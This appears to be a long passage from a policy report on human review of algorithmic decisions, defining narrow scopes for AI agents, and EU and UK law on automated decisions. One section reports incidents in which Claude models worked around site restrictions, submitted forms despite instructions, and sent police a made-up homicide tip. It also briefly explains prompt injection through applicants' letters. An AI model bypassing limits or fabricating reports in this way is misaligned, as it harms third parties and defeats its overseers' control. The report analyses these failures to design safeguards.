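Accepting bad advice is the better-known failure. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions taken "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green compared the role these documents give people with research on how people use automated advice, and concluded that the vast majority of the evidence shows people cannot perform that role reliably.

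Much of that research concerns automation bias, which can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a permit officer overlooks an expired car registration. In an error of commission, a person follows the system despite evidence against it, as when the officer signs a refusal although the file contains a lease for a flat on the street. Green reports that training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

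Expertise offers only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

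Reviewing an agent's finished work is harder still if the work looks complete. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks, which participants had been told covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than others. An officer's confidence that a file is in order is therefore poor evidence that the file is correct.

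Relying on an AI system may make reviewers worse at catching its errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Nicolas Spatola summarises his own experiments on different forms of AI assistance. Systems that gave direct answers, rather than helping people deliberate, were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors. The summary includes no figures, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

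### Why rare errors make poor reviewers

After opening two hundred correct drafts in a row, a reviewer rightly concludes that the next one is probably correct too. One of the regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking a system's work at first, then leaving it unchecked once it seemed to be doing a good job. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that banks using AI agents worry their staff will do the same.

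Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School turned this into an economic argument, which Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains for managers. Careful reading takes effort, and that effort achieves less as errors become rarer. An organisation therefore has to pay more and more for vigilance as its system improves, and at some point it may sensibly prefer a less reliable system that keeps reviewers attentive.

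*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that pays a reviewer only for accuracy, the payment needed to sustain her effort grows without limit as the system's error rate approaches zero. Suppose the city pays her a fixed sum for each correct result, and she corrects half of the system's errors if she reads carefully and none if she doesn't. At an error rate of 2%, careful reading earns her that sum on one extra file in a hundred. At 0.2%, it earns her the sum on only one extra file in a thousand. Each file still takes just as long to read, so the city has to pay ten times as much per correct result to make the effort worthwhile. Spot checks and comparisons with colleagues do not solve the problem.

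The proof assumes a reviewer who cares only about money and effort. Most nurses and permit officers care about other things too, but some of those things also give them reason to follow the machine. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that bail judges made 30–40% more lenient decisions in marginal cases when an algorithm recommended leniency. One explanation is that the recommendation made the consequences of a mistake less serious for the judge. An officer who makes a mistake by following the program has an excuse that she would not have if she had overruled it.

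Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI grew careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. But the caseworkers whom Gosciak and colleagues tested did better with the better chatbot. Even if a reviewer becomes less vigilant, improvements in the system can more than make up for it. The better decisions then come from the system, and the city is paying for a reviewer who contributes less and less.

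### How often officials overrule a system

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported violence will suffer it again. Officers may raise the score by hand. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Officials gave about the same figure in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). A judicial review examined 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. VioGén had scored 55 of these women as at negligible or low risk.

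Neither figure shows how good the officers' judgement was. The review covered only cases that had ended in a killing. The acceptance rate barely distinguishes careful reviewers from careless ones when a system is usually right. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, a faultless reviewer would accept 98% of its output, and someone who never opened a file would accept 100%. Measuring what reviewers add requires knowing whether they overrule the system in the right cases.

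NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of whether bail judges in one US city improved on an algorithm's recommendations between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm for 12% of the defendants it would have released and 54% of those it would have detained. On average, the misconduct rate among the defendants a judge released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the researchers would have expected if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release.

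*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compares bail judges with an algorithm whose recommendations they could override. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm did not consider, such as drug use and the ability to pay bail. The weaker judges released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The two groups had similar years of experience, so a court could not have identified the better judges by seniority.

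Field evidence from other settings is mixed. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes how judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, while staff who screened reports of child neglect in Pennsylvania reduced a racial disparity in their algorithm's output. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports on a court algorithm that did worse alone than the judge it advised and did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

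Most of this evidence is about predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime next month, which a bail judge cannot look up. A permit officer can check an address by reading the lease. Review would probably work better where the file contains the answer and the program has not used it, because the officer has little to add if the program has already read the lease correctly.

### When review creates more errors than it removes

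Reviewers remove some errors and introduce others. In a hypothetical city, a permit program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors, leaving 10, but also wrongly overturns 2% of the 980 correct decisions, adding about 20. The city ends up with about 30 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if she had not reviewed them. If the program had made 100 errors, the same reviewer would have left 50 and added 18, cutting the total to 68.

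In general, if f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, the error rate after review is p(1 − c) + f(1 − p). Review reduces errors only if

p > f / (c + f).

For this reviewer, the break-even error rate is 0.02/0.52, or about 38 errors in 1,000 decisions. The more reliable the system is, the more careful she has to be with its correct decisions. If the system makes one error in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who catches half of all errors adds more errors than she removes when she wrongly overturns more than about one in 2,000 correct decisions.

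A reviewer who overrules at random is as likely to overturn a right decision as a wrong one, so c equals f and she helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time. A reviewer who approves everything has a c and an f of zero, so her only effect is the cost of her salary to the city. Tiredness matters if it changes the ratio of c to f. If the reviewer in the example caught only a fifth of errors but still overturned 2% of correct decisions, the break-even point would rise to about 91 errors in 1,000.

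It is reasonable to guess that reviewers catch half of the errors, though that may be generous. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted writing, 639 participants caught on average 54% of 12 planted errors. The programmers in the coding experiment fixed 39%. Organisations seldom measure f, although it matters just as much. Among the caseworkers with the best chatbots, f must have been around a fifth, and at that level review would do harm unless the system were wrong very often.

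Errors often differ in seriousness, but the calculation counts them all equally. If all 1,000 decisions are refusals, the reviewer corrects 10 wrongful refusals and wrongly grants about 20 permits. The city may well decide that a wrongful refusal is more than twice as bad as a wrongly granted permit, in which case the review is worth having even though it increases the number of errors.

### Better review

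Defenders of review can fairly reply that most of these experiments tested a poor version of it, in which the reviewer sees the machine's answer and then decides whether to disagree. One remedy is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions, though he doubts that any design will solve the problem entirely. In the permit office, an officer would decide from the file alone, and a colleague would look at any case where she and the program disagreed. This would use up most of the time the program was meant to save. Careful review of any kind may do the same, since the programmers who found the hidden mistake spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it.

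As another remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting deliberate AI errors in a small share of the reviewer's files and paying her a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5% of files are planted and the bonus is €10, effort that raises her catch rate by 50 percentage points earns her an average of 25 cents a file. This incentive doesn't depend on p, so it stays the same as the system makes fewer errors. Past mistakes that staff have corrected make realistic test files. The office has to keep the planted files from taking effect, and the scheme works only if reviewers cannot tell them apart from the rest.

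When the answer is simply yes or no, a reviewer could collect the bonus every time by overturning everything. Yin and colleagues' model leaves this out because it assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. An office would also need to plant files that it knows to be correct and penalise the reviewer for overturning them. It could then measure both c and f.

Reviewers probably need to see errors often to stay alert. In the coding experiment, participants who had just seen the agent fail visibly caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in the next task. If one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that the added alertness fades quickly. Warnings seem to help even less. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people misclassified 35% of the samples on which the AI tended to mislead them, and 32%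 if they had been told that it could be wrong. People without the AI misclassified 4%. The warning helped more in a later phase, when the rates were 24% without it and 15% with it. The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit in their 2024 analysis, but in 2026 they found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

The most promising remedy is to give reviewers fewer, harder cases. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also provide a method for deciding which cases to automate and where to give people the AI's help. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although it could not show that the division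 caused them.

The break-even formula explains why this should help. Suppose, again for illustration, that the permit program can pick out 100 doubtful files that contain 15 of its 20 errors. If the same reviewer reads only those files, she catches seven or eight errors and wrongly changes about two correct decisions, so the total falls from 20 errors to about 14. When she read all 1,000 files, it rose to 30. The gain depends on how well the program identifies doubtful files, because no one now sees the five errors in the other 900. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) also recommend human approval before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. They warn that constant requests for approval lead people to consent out of habit and only superficially. Yet only six of the 63 public papers and documents on AI agents that they examined made clear where such checkpoints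 sit.

Offices could also choose reviewers by their results, which they can measure by planting test files among the cases under review. A reviewer who performed as well as the best tenth of bail judges would be worth a very high salary.

### What review does besides catching errors

Review may be useful even if it catches few errors. It gives the office information, because an officer who overturns three refusals on the same street in a week may have found a fault in the register. It may also deter applicants from submitting forged leases and vendors from skipping tests, because someone might check. The experiments described here measured the quality of single decisions, so they could not have detected either benefit.

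An office can get both benefits without having a person read every file. It can learn about faults from a random sample, as long as someone also checks the reviewer's corrections. In the first example, only about 10 of the reviewer's 30 corrections were right, and an office that treated all 30 as the program's errors would change rules that were working. Deterrence depends more on a real chance of inspection than on inspecting every file.

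Green suspects that the people in charge approve doubtful systems because someone will be checking them, and that the reviewer may later take the blame. If he is right, a weak reviewer can lower the quality of a system, because the people who might have improved it believe she is dealing with the problem.

### What weak review supports

Weak human review is a reason to relax control only if the system is good enough without it. The permit program with 20 errors in 1,000 may be good enough if refusals are easy to correct and the city accepts the remaining errors. The officers would then do more good by answering applicants who complain and reading the doubtful files.

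Where a competent reviewer could still prevent serious harm, weak review should be improved. In Spain, about 14% of the women whom VioGén placed at low risk reported further harm, according to The Star. Police officers who accept 95% of its scores may be adding little, but with that much harm among women rated low risk, the score is hardly fit to be used alone. Officers might add more if they assessed each woman's situation before seeing her score.

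Weak review is sometimes a reason not to use the system at all. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. Green objects that if the court would not have trusted the tool without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for trusting it with that oversight. He wants agencies to present evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then seek public approval, before they use the algorithm.

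Passing the break-even point is therefore not enough to justify keeping the program. If the city does keep it, a reviewer who cuts the errors from 100 to 68 is well worth having. But if officers working without the program would have made only 50 errors, the city should give the applications back to them.

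## Defining a narrow task and keeping a system within it

Premise 3 of the argument for relaxing control is that the system stays within its scope. Nobody can check this until the scope is written down in detail. "Parking permits" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether the program may decide carers' applications as well as residents', cancel permits as well as grant them, or continue after the council changes the rules.

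### What a scope has to settle

The city could authorise its program to handle renewals only for adults in three named districts who have one registered car and whose address matches the population register. The program could grant a renewal or pass the file to an officer, but do nothing else. It could grant at most 200 renewals a day, each for no more than a year. The authorisation would end on 31 December. If a renewal turned out to be wrong, the city could withdraw it on a month's notice.

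These terms cover the scope's cases, actions, people, amounts and period, and whether the city can undo the result. The end date forces someone to review the arrangement, which matters because scope tends to grow after approval. Reversibility is the easiest to misjudge, because a database entry that is easy to undo may have permanent effects outside the database. The city can easily withdraw a permit, but a man who gave up his rented garage when the permit arrived may not get the garage back.

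Organisations often have no single document that contains such terms. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, complain that development teams bury them in prompts, tool settings and runtime policies. They propose a separate policy that sorts an agent's possible actions into three tiers. The agent may take autonomous actions without review, may propose advisory actions but needs a human to approve them, and may never take prohibited actions, whatever its instructions.

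The main example in Arora and colleagues' scheme is an imagined agent that coordinates a patient's discharge from hospital. It may read the chart and compare medication lists on its own, and draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but it may never sign the discharge order or change a standing medication order. Every step that changes the patient's legal position therefore stays with people, so the example is of little help to a hospital that wants to delegate one of those steps. Arora and colleagues developed the scheme with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet validated it on working systems.

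The policy also has to specify the number of attempts, the level of uncertainty and the deadline at which the agent abandons a task. Arora and colleagues regard the lack of such conditions as a common source of runaway behaviour, since an agent without them may keep trying.

They would also have the team ask, before building anything, whether the task needs an agent. Good candidates are tasks whose steps nobody can lay out in advance, that involve free text that fixed rules handle badly, and that require action in several computer systems. A renewal with a matching address has none of these features, and could be granted by a few lines of ordinary code that an auditor could read.

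The features that justify using an AI agent also make its task hard to define narrowly. A city that needs an agent to make sense of applications probably can't state exactly which ones it wants to grant, since it would hardly need the agent if it could.

### Narrow in one respect and wide in another

People call a task narrow when it involves few kinds of cases, when the system can take very few actions, or when those actions have little consequence. A task can easily have one of these properties without the others.

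An asylum decision is narrow only in the sense that a system making it would choose between two outputs, yes and no. Whoever decides must judge whether a story of persecution is true, often through an interpreter, and the story may come from almost anywhere in the world. A wrong refusal may send someone back to be killed.

A system with narrow inputs may still have broad authority, like a shop's chatbot that answers only questions about opening hours but runs on a staff account that could delete the customer database. The consequences of an action also depend on what other systems and offices do with it. At a tax office, an agent that only updates addresses has narrow inputs and narrow authority, but every later notice goes to the address it entered. As in the MIDAS case, a person can lose wages by failing to answer a notice that never reached her.

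Each property supports a different part of the case for relaxing control. Narrow inputs make a test more informative, because the test cases resemble the ones that will arrive. Narrow authority limits the damage if the test missed something. Mild consequences allow the organisation to accept more of the errors that remain. Showing that a task has one of these properties does not show that it has the others, which matters when a legal rule depends on the word "narrow", as with the "narrow procedural task" in EU law.

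### Built for one task, or kept to one

An old-fashioned permit program can only process permits. If a carer applies, the form has no box for her, and her application visibly fails. A general-purpose language model that the city has told to handle permits could also give legal advice or fill in a form on another website, so something has to keep it within its scope.

The general model's failures are also harder to notice. It will usually produce a fluent decision on the carer's application, in the same format as its decisions on ordinary renewals, so an officer who sees only the result can't tell that the case fell outside the task. This makes its failures to escalate more dangerous than the old program's. But the model can read the carer's covering letter and detect that her application isn't an ordinary renewal, which the old program never could, so it could be much better at escalating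 such cases.

The model also reads text from strangers, and it may treat a sentence in an applicant's letter as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can divert the model to a different task, which can't happen with a form that has four boxes.

The supplier of a general model can replace it while the task stays the same. Arora and colleagues would then have the team retest for accuracy and also check that the new model still respects the limits of each tier and escalates when it should.

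### The conditions in which a car may drive itself

Car makers have a well-developed way of describing a system's scope, called the operational design domain. Its conditions can cover the surroundings, the area, the time of day, and the kinds of road or traffic that must be present or absent, according to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which follows a widely used standard from the engineering association SAE. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only on well-maintained, controlled-access motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather. The other is a vehicle that drives only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

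An operational design domain describes the conditions in which the designers intend a car to operate, but the car may still be unsafe in those conditions or leave them. Safety guidance from the University of York therefore also requires the car to operate safely within the conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. To do so, it can hand control to a human driver or reach a "minimum risk condition", such as a stop at the side of the road. If the maker cannot show that the car is safe enough within the conditions, it may have to restrict them further.

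Under this approach, the evidence determines the scope. A city would test the program on renewals before deciding which ones to automate. If the program often failed with students, the city would remove them from the scope and test the program on the remaining cases.

Regulators have written this idea into rules for self-driving vehicles. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the draft United Nations rules require a safety case, in which the manufacturer identifies the hazards and shows that it has validated the system for its intended scope. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events. A UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026, and they are the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).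 An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects them to enter into force in January 2027.

An office that borrows the idea needs its own version of the safe state. A car in difficulty can usually pull over, but leaving a case to wait for a person may cause harm. If a doubtful renewal sits in an officer's queue and the old permit expires, the resident gets a fine. A patient may run out of tablets, and a creditor may lose a claim altogether if nobody files it before the deadline. The scope therefore has to specify what happens to people while their cases wait. The city could, for instance, extend the old permit automatically until an officer has decided.

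### Weapons that fire without approval of each shot

Warships' close-in weapon systems, such as the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, are a hard case for the view that an irreversible act always needs a person's approval. These missile defences date from the 1970s, and Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that they can fire on their own without AI. They still count as autonomous weapons under the US Department of Defense's definition.

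These systems operate within tight limits. A person has to switch the system on. It then searches for, tracks and fires at whatever matches a preset profile, such as an angle of approach and a speed between the minimum and maximum that operators have set. Crews use it as a last resort to protect their own ship, against objects and not people. They supervise it in real time and could physically disable it if it stopped responding to commands.

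But the profile contains only measurements, which do not include whose aircraft is approaching. Schraagen notes that these weapons will also destroy a friendly target that fits the criteria. A weapon that did so would be operating within its written scope, and only the people who switch it on and watch it could prevent the mistake. Similarly, the permit program might renew the permit of a man who has died, because his car is still registered and his address still matches.

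Arora and colleagues would rule out an agent for any task involving irreversible or high-stakes actions, even if the task otherwise suits one. Automated ship defences are an exception to that rule because waiting can also do irreversible harm. A missile that nobody stops may sink the ship before anyone can approve a shot. Irreversibility therefore counts against automation only after it has been weighed against the harm of delay. Few offices can use this argument, because most of their decisions can wait. A city has weeks to decide on a permit, and a lender can sue next month. The strongest civilian case is probably renewing a prescription for a patient whose tablets run out on a Saturday night.

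Someone who accepts a ship's gun can still reject a weapon with a similar target profile but looser limits on place and time. A loitering munition such as the Harpy, which Schraagen also discusses, may have an equally exact profile, but it searches a general area, so whoever launches it knows much less about what else will be near the target when it strikes. If an organisation extends one dimension of a system's scope, its old evidence may no longer hold, even if the other dimensions stay the same.

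### Recognising a case that does not belong

York's requirement that the car detect when its conditions no longer hold is the hardest one to carry over to office work. A car can measure its speed and position, and a permit program can just as easily compare two addresses or count registered cars. Other conditions appear in free text, such as a letter in which a resident mentions that she now lives mainly at her mother's, and detecting them takes a model that understands the letter. Others do not appear in the file at all. For example, a woman hiding from a violent husband has good reason not to mention it on a form.

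When the same model both decides a case and judges whether it is unusual, one misreading can cause a wrong decision and also prevent the case from being escalated. For example, a model that misreads "my mother's flat" as the applicant's own address will grant the wrong renewal and won't escalate the case.

A system can also err by escalating too readily. Schraagen complained that self-driving cars brake hard for pigeons, which human drivers know how to handle, and so cause rear-end collisions. Any system that must recognise its own limits can make this kind of mistake. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 permit files fall outside a program's scope. The program detects 18 of them but also escalates 5% of the other 980. Officers then receive 67 files, 49 of which did not need their attention, while the program decides two cases outside its scope. If it escalates more readily to catch those two,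 officers receive even more files and begin to expect that most are harmless.

The city can make detection less important by having the program decide a file only when fixed checks confirm every condition, instead of deciding every file unless something looks odd. Any application that comes with a letter then goes to an officer, whatever the letter contains. A list of permitted items, like the drug lists in Utah's scheme for automated prescription renewals, has the same advantage, because the system does not have to determine whether an unlisted item is unusual. However, officers will read many letters that turn out not to matter. The woman in hiding still needs some other protection, such as a confidential way to keep her file out of the program.

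A case can also leave the scope after the system has accepted it. For example, a resident might apply for a renewal on Monday and change her address on Wednesday, before the system grants the renewal on Friday. The system should check that the case is still within scope just before its decision takes effect.

### Limits that exist only as instructions

The easiest way to keep a general model within a scope is to describe the scope in its instructions, but this works only as far as the model follows them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took actions nobody had intended, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. In most cases, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model could not finish its task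 as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies. These incidents show that models sometimes work around restrictions, but not how often.

Some of the incidents involved submitting a form, the step that gives many acts their legal effect. In one evaluation, a model had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it mistook the last click for one that led to another confirmation page. The model apparently didn't defy the instruction on purpose, but that wouldn't help an applicant or a court affected by the submission.

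In another case, a model's instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. A list of prohibited actions covers only what its author thought of, so an organisation is usually safer listing the few actions it permits.

Training may be part of the explanation. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting round tool restrictions. A model trained on such rewards will tend to treat a limit as an obstacle to finishing its task. Arora and colleagues' point about giving up also applies, because an agent with an approved way to give up has less reason to try to finish the task by unapproved means.

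Anthropic concluded that better training alone may not prevent unintended actions, and that models also need restricted access, monitoring and several layers of safeguards. It has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. According to The Tribune, the company's detection and blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in its tests. Stopping known cases is a sensible minimum, but it is weaker evidence that the tools would stop cases nobody has found yet.

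An organisation should therefore use something outside the model to enforce any limit that matters, because the model may ignore or misread an instruction. A technical limit does not depend on the model's cooperation, but a capable model may still get past a badly built one. Some of the restrictions that Anthropic's models worked around were technical.

### A refund of up to 100 dollars

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent refund customers whose parcels never arrived. The agent may refund up to $100 per order, within 30 days, to the card used for the purchase. Larger claims and all refusals go to staff. On an ordinary day, the agent makes 15 refunds averaging $60, or $900 in total.

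The shop starts by putting these terms in the agent's instructions. This will stop most improper refunds, because models usually follow their instructions. But a customer who is owed $180 may ask for two refunds of $90, and an agent trying to be helpful may approve both, since each is under the limit.

A fixed rule is ordinary code that sits between the agent and the payment system and checks each request. It works regardless of what the model does. It will stop the split refund if it adds up all refunds on the same order, but not if it checks each payment separately. The rule also needs facts that do not come from the agent. If a refund requires that the parcel be missing, and the agent decides this from the customer's message, the check still depends on the agent's judgment. The courier's tracking record would be a better source, though couriers also make mistakes.

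An agent may be able to do more than it is authorized to do. If it works through an employee's login, it has that employee's access, which might include issuing refunds of $5,000 and changing a customer's card details. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish an agent's access to a system from its authority, and to back written instructions with technical safeguards.

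The remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) count this among the clearest areas of agreement about agents, in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research. They want permissions to be granted for each task, not permanently to the agent. The shop could give its agent a single tool that refunds an existing order to the original card. The agent then could not send money to a new card, whatever a customer told it or whatever mistake the model made, unless the tool itself had a flaw. The tool would still refund a customer who lied about a missing parcel.

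A limit on each refund does little without a limit on their number. If something goes wrong overnight and the agent pays 3,000 refunds of $100, the shop loses $300,000. With a daily cap of $2,000, enforced by the payment system, the most it can lose is

maximum loss = daily cap × number of days until someone stops it.

If staff check every morning, the shop's cap limits losses to about $2,000. The model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. If the shop took that long to discover an error, its cap would allow losses of $144,000. A cap also delays legitimate refunds. If a warehouse fire destroys 60 parcels worth $60 each, the agent can refund 33 customers on the first day, and the other 27 have to wait even though their refunds are within its scope.

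Escalation does not have to depend entirely on the model. The shop can use fixed rules to send staff every claim over $100 and any customer's second claim. It is harder to write a rule for recognising a message that sounds like the start of a legal dispute. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose using fixed rules for explicit limits and a language model for ambiguous cases. They illustrate the idea with a customer-service email agent but have not tested it empirically. Ambiguous cases would still depend on a model's judgement, but the shop could at least use a different model from the one that pays the refunds, so that one misreading is less likely to affect both the refund and the decision to escalate.

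Logs don't prevent wrong payments by themselves, but they help people notice them sooner. If the payment system writes the logs, they don't depend on what the model reports. An agent's own account of its work is much less useful, and Bengio and colleagues insist that monitoring run independently of the agent. Someone reading the log may see that one address has reported six missing parcels, but not whether the parcels arrived, because the log records only the agent's payments.

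Finally, someone has to be able to stop the agent. Typing "stop" into the conversation only gives it another instruction, which it may not follow. Bengio and colleagues want shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot alter, with milder options, such as slowing or pausing it, before full termination. The shop can cancel the agent's payment credential, which stops further payments whatever the model does next. This doesn't recover money already sent, so some of the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues review also call for ways to reverse an agent's actions. The simplest way to do that here is for the payment system to hold every refund for a day, so that the shop can cancel it before the money is released.

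Even with these safeguards, one in ten of the agent's refunds may go to a customer whose parcel did arrive. That would cost the shop $90 a day, or about $33,000 a year. The safeguards would let these refunds through because each is for a real order, under the limit, to the right card and within the daily cap. To find such errors, the shop has to test whether the agent's decisions are right.

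## How the law treats decisions made without a human

A city may have defined its program's scope in writing, enforced it in code and tested the results, but still lack the legal power to let the program decide. Some laws forbid fully automated decisions except in listed cases, while others permit them with safeguards. Elsewhere, legality depends on whether the rules leave an official any discretion, how much harm a wrong decision could do, or whether the program is granting or refusing a request. Several of these tests can apply to one office at once.

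### Forbidden, with exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 covers decisions about individuals' loans and parking permits, including approvals, but not the stock orders that a retailer's program sends to a wholesaler's program, because it protects only individuals.

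In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for organisations to avoid the article by having software prepare decisions that people formally make. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

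The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. On that basis the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision. Otherwise SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation, because it had formally decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The CJEU also called Article 22 a "prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so a city cannot simply automate its decisions and wait for complaints.

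The judgment creates a problem for reliable systems, because even careful officers accept nearly everything a good program drafts, which also looks like "almost all". As the program improves, the city will find it harder to show that its officers make the decisions. The best evidence would be that the officers read the lease themselves and reached their own view. The CJEU did not set a rate of agreement above which a recommendation becomes a decision.

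The law requires access to a person even when an automated system is accurate. According to the CJEU, a national law that authorises automated decisions must require suitable statistical methods and measures to minimise errors. It must also give people at least the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to challenge the decision.

The EU may soon loosen the contract exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law that would reword Article 22. According to Mondaq's summary, a company could automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then automate its loan decisions even if its staff could assess the applications. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would also turn a prohibition with limited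 exceptions into a permission with conditions.

National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, moved partway towards the critics' position. The Council's April note on its draft text, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains that the draft now keeps the prohibition, as several delegations wanted. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still accepts the Commission's point about contracts in its explanatory recitals, and adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

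The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, and only then can the two sides negotiate. The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026. The change to the contract exception would mostly matter to lenders, insurers and employers. A city does not decide on parking permits or benefits under a contract with the applicant, so it would still need a law that authorises automation.

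### Allowed, with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy.

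Under the new articles, an organisation may automate most significant decisions without first finding an exception. It must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules remain strict for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. To automate a decision that uses such data, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law.

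These rules apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The articles do not fully define this phrase, but they require anyone applying it to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. They also let ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* distinguishes a person who reviews the decision and has discretion to change it from one who rubber-stamps it. Chambers, writing about recruitment, adds that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

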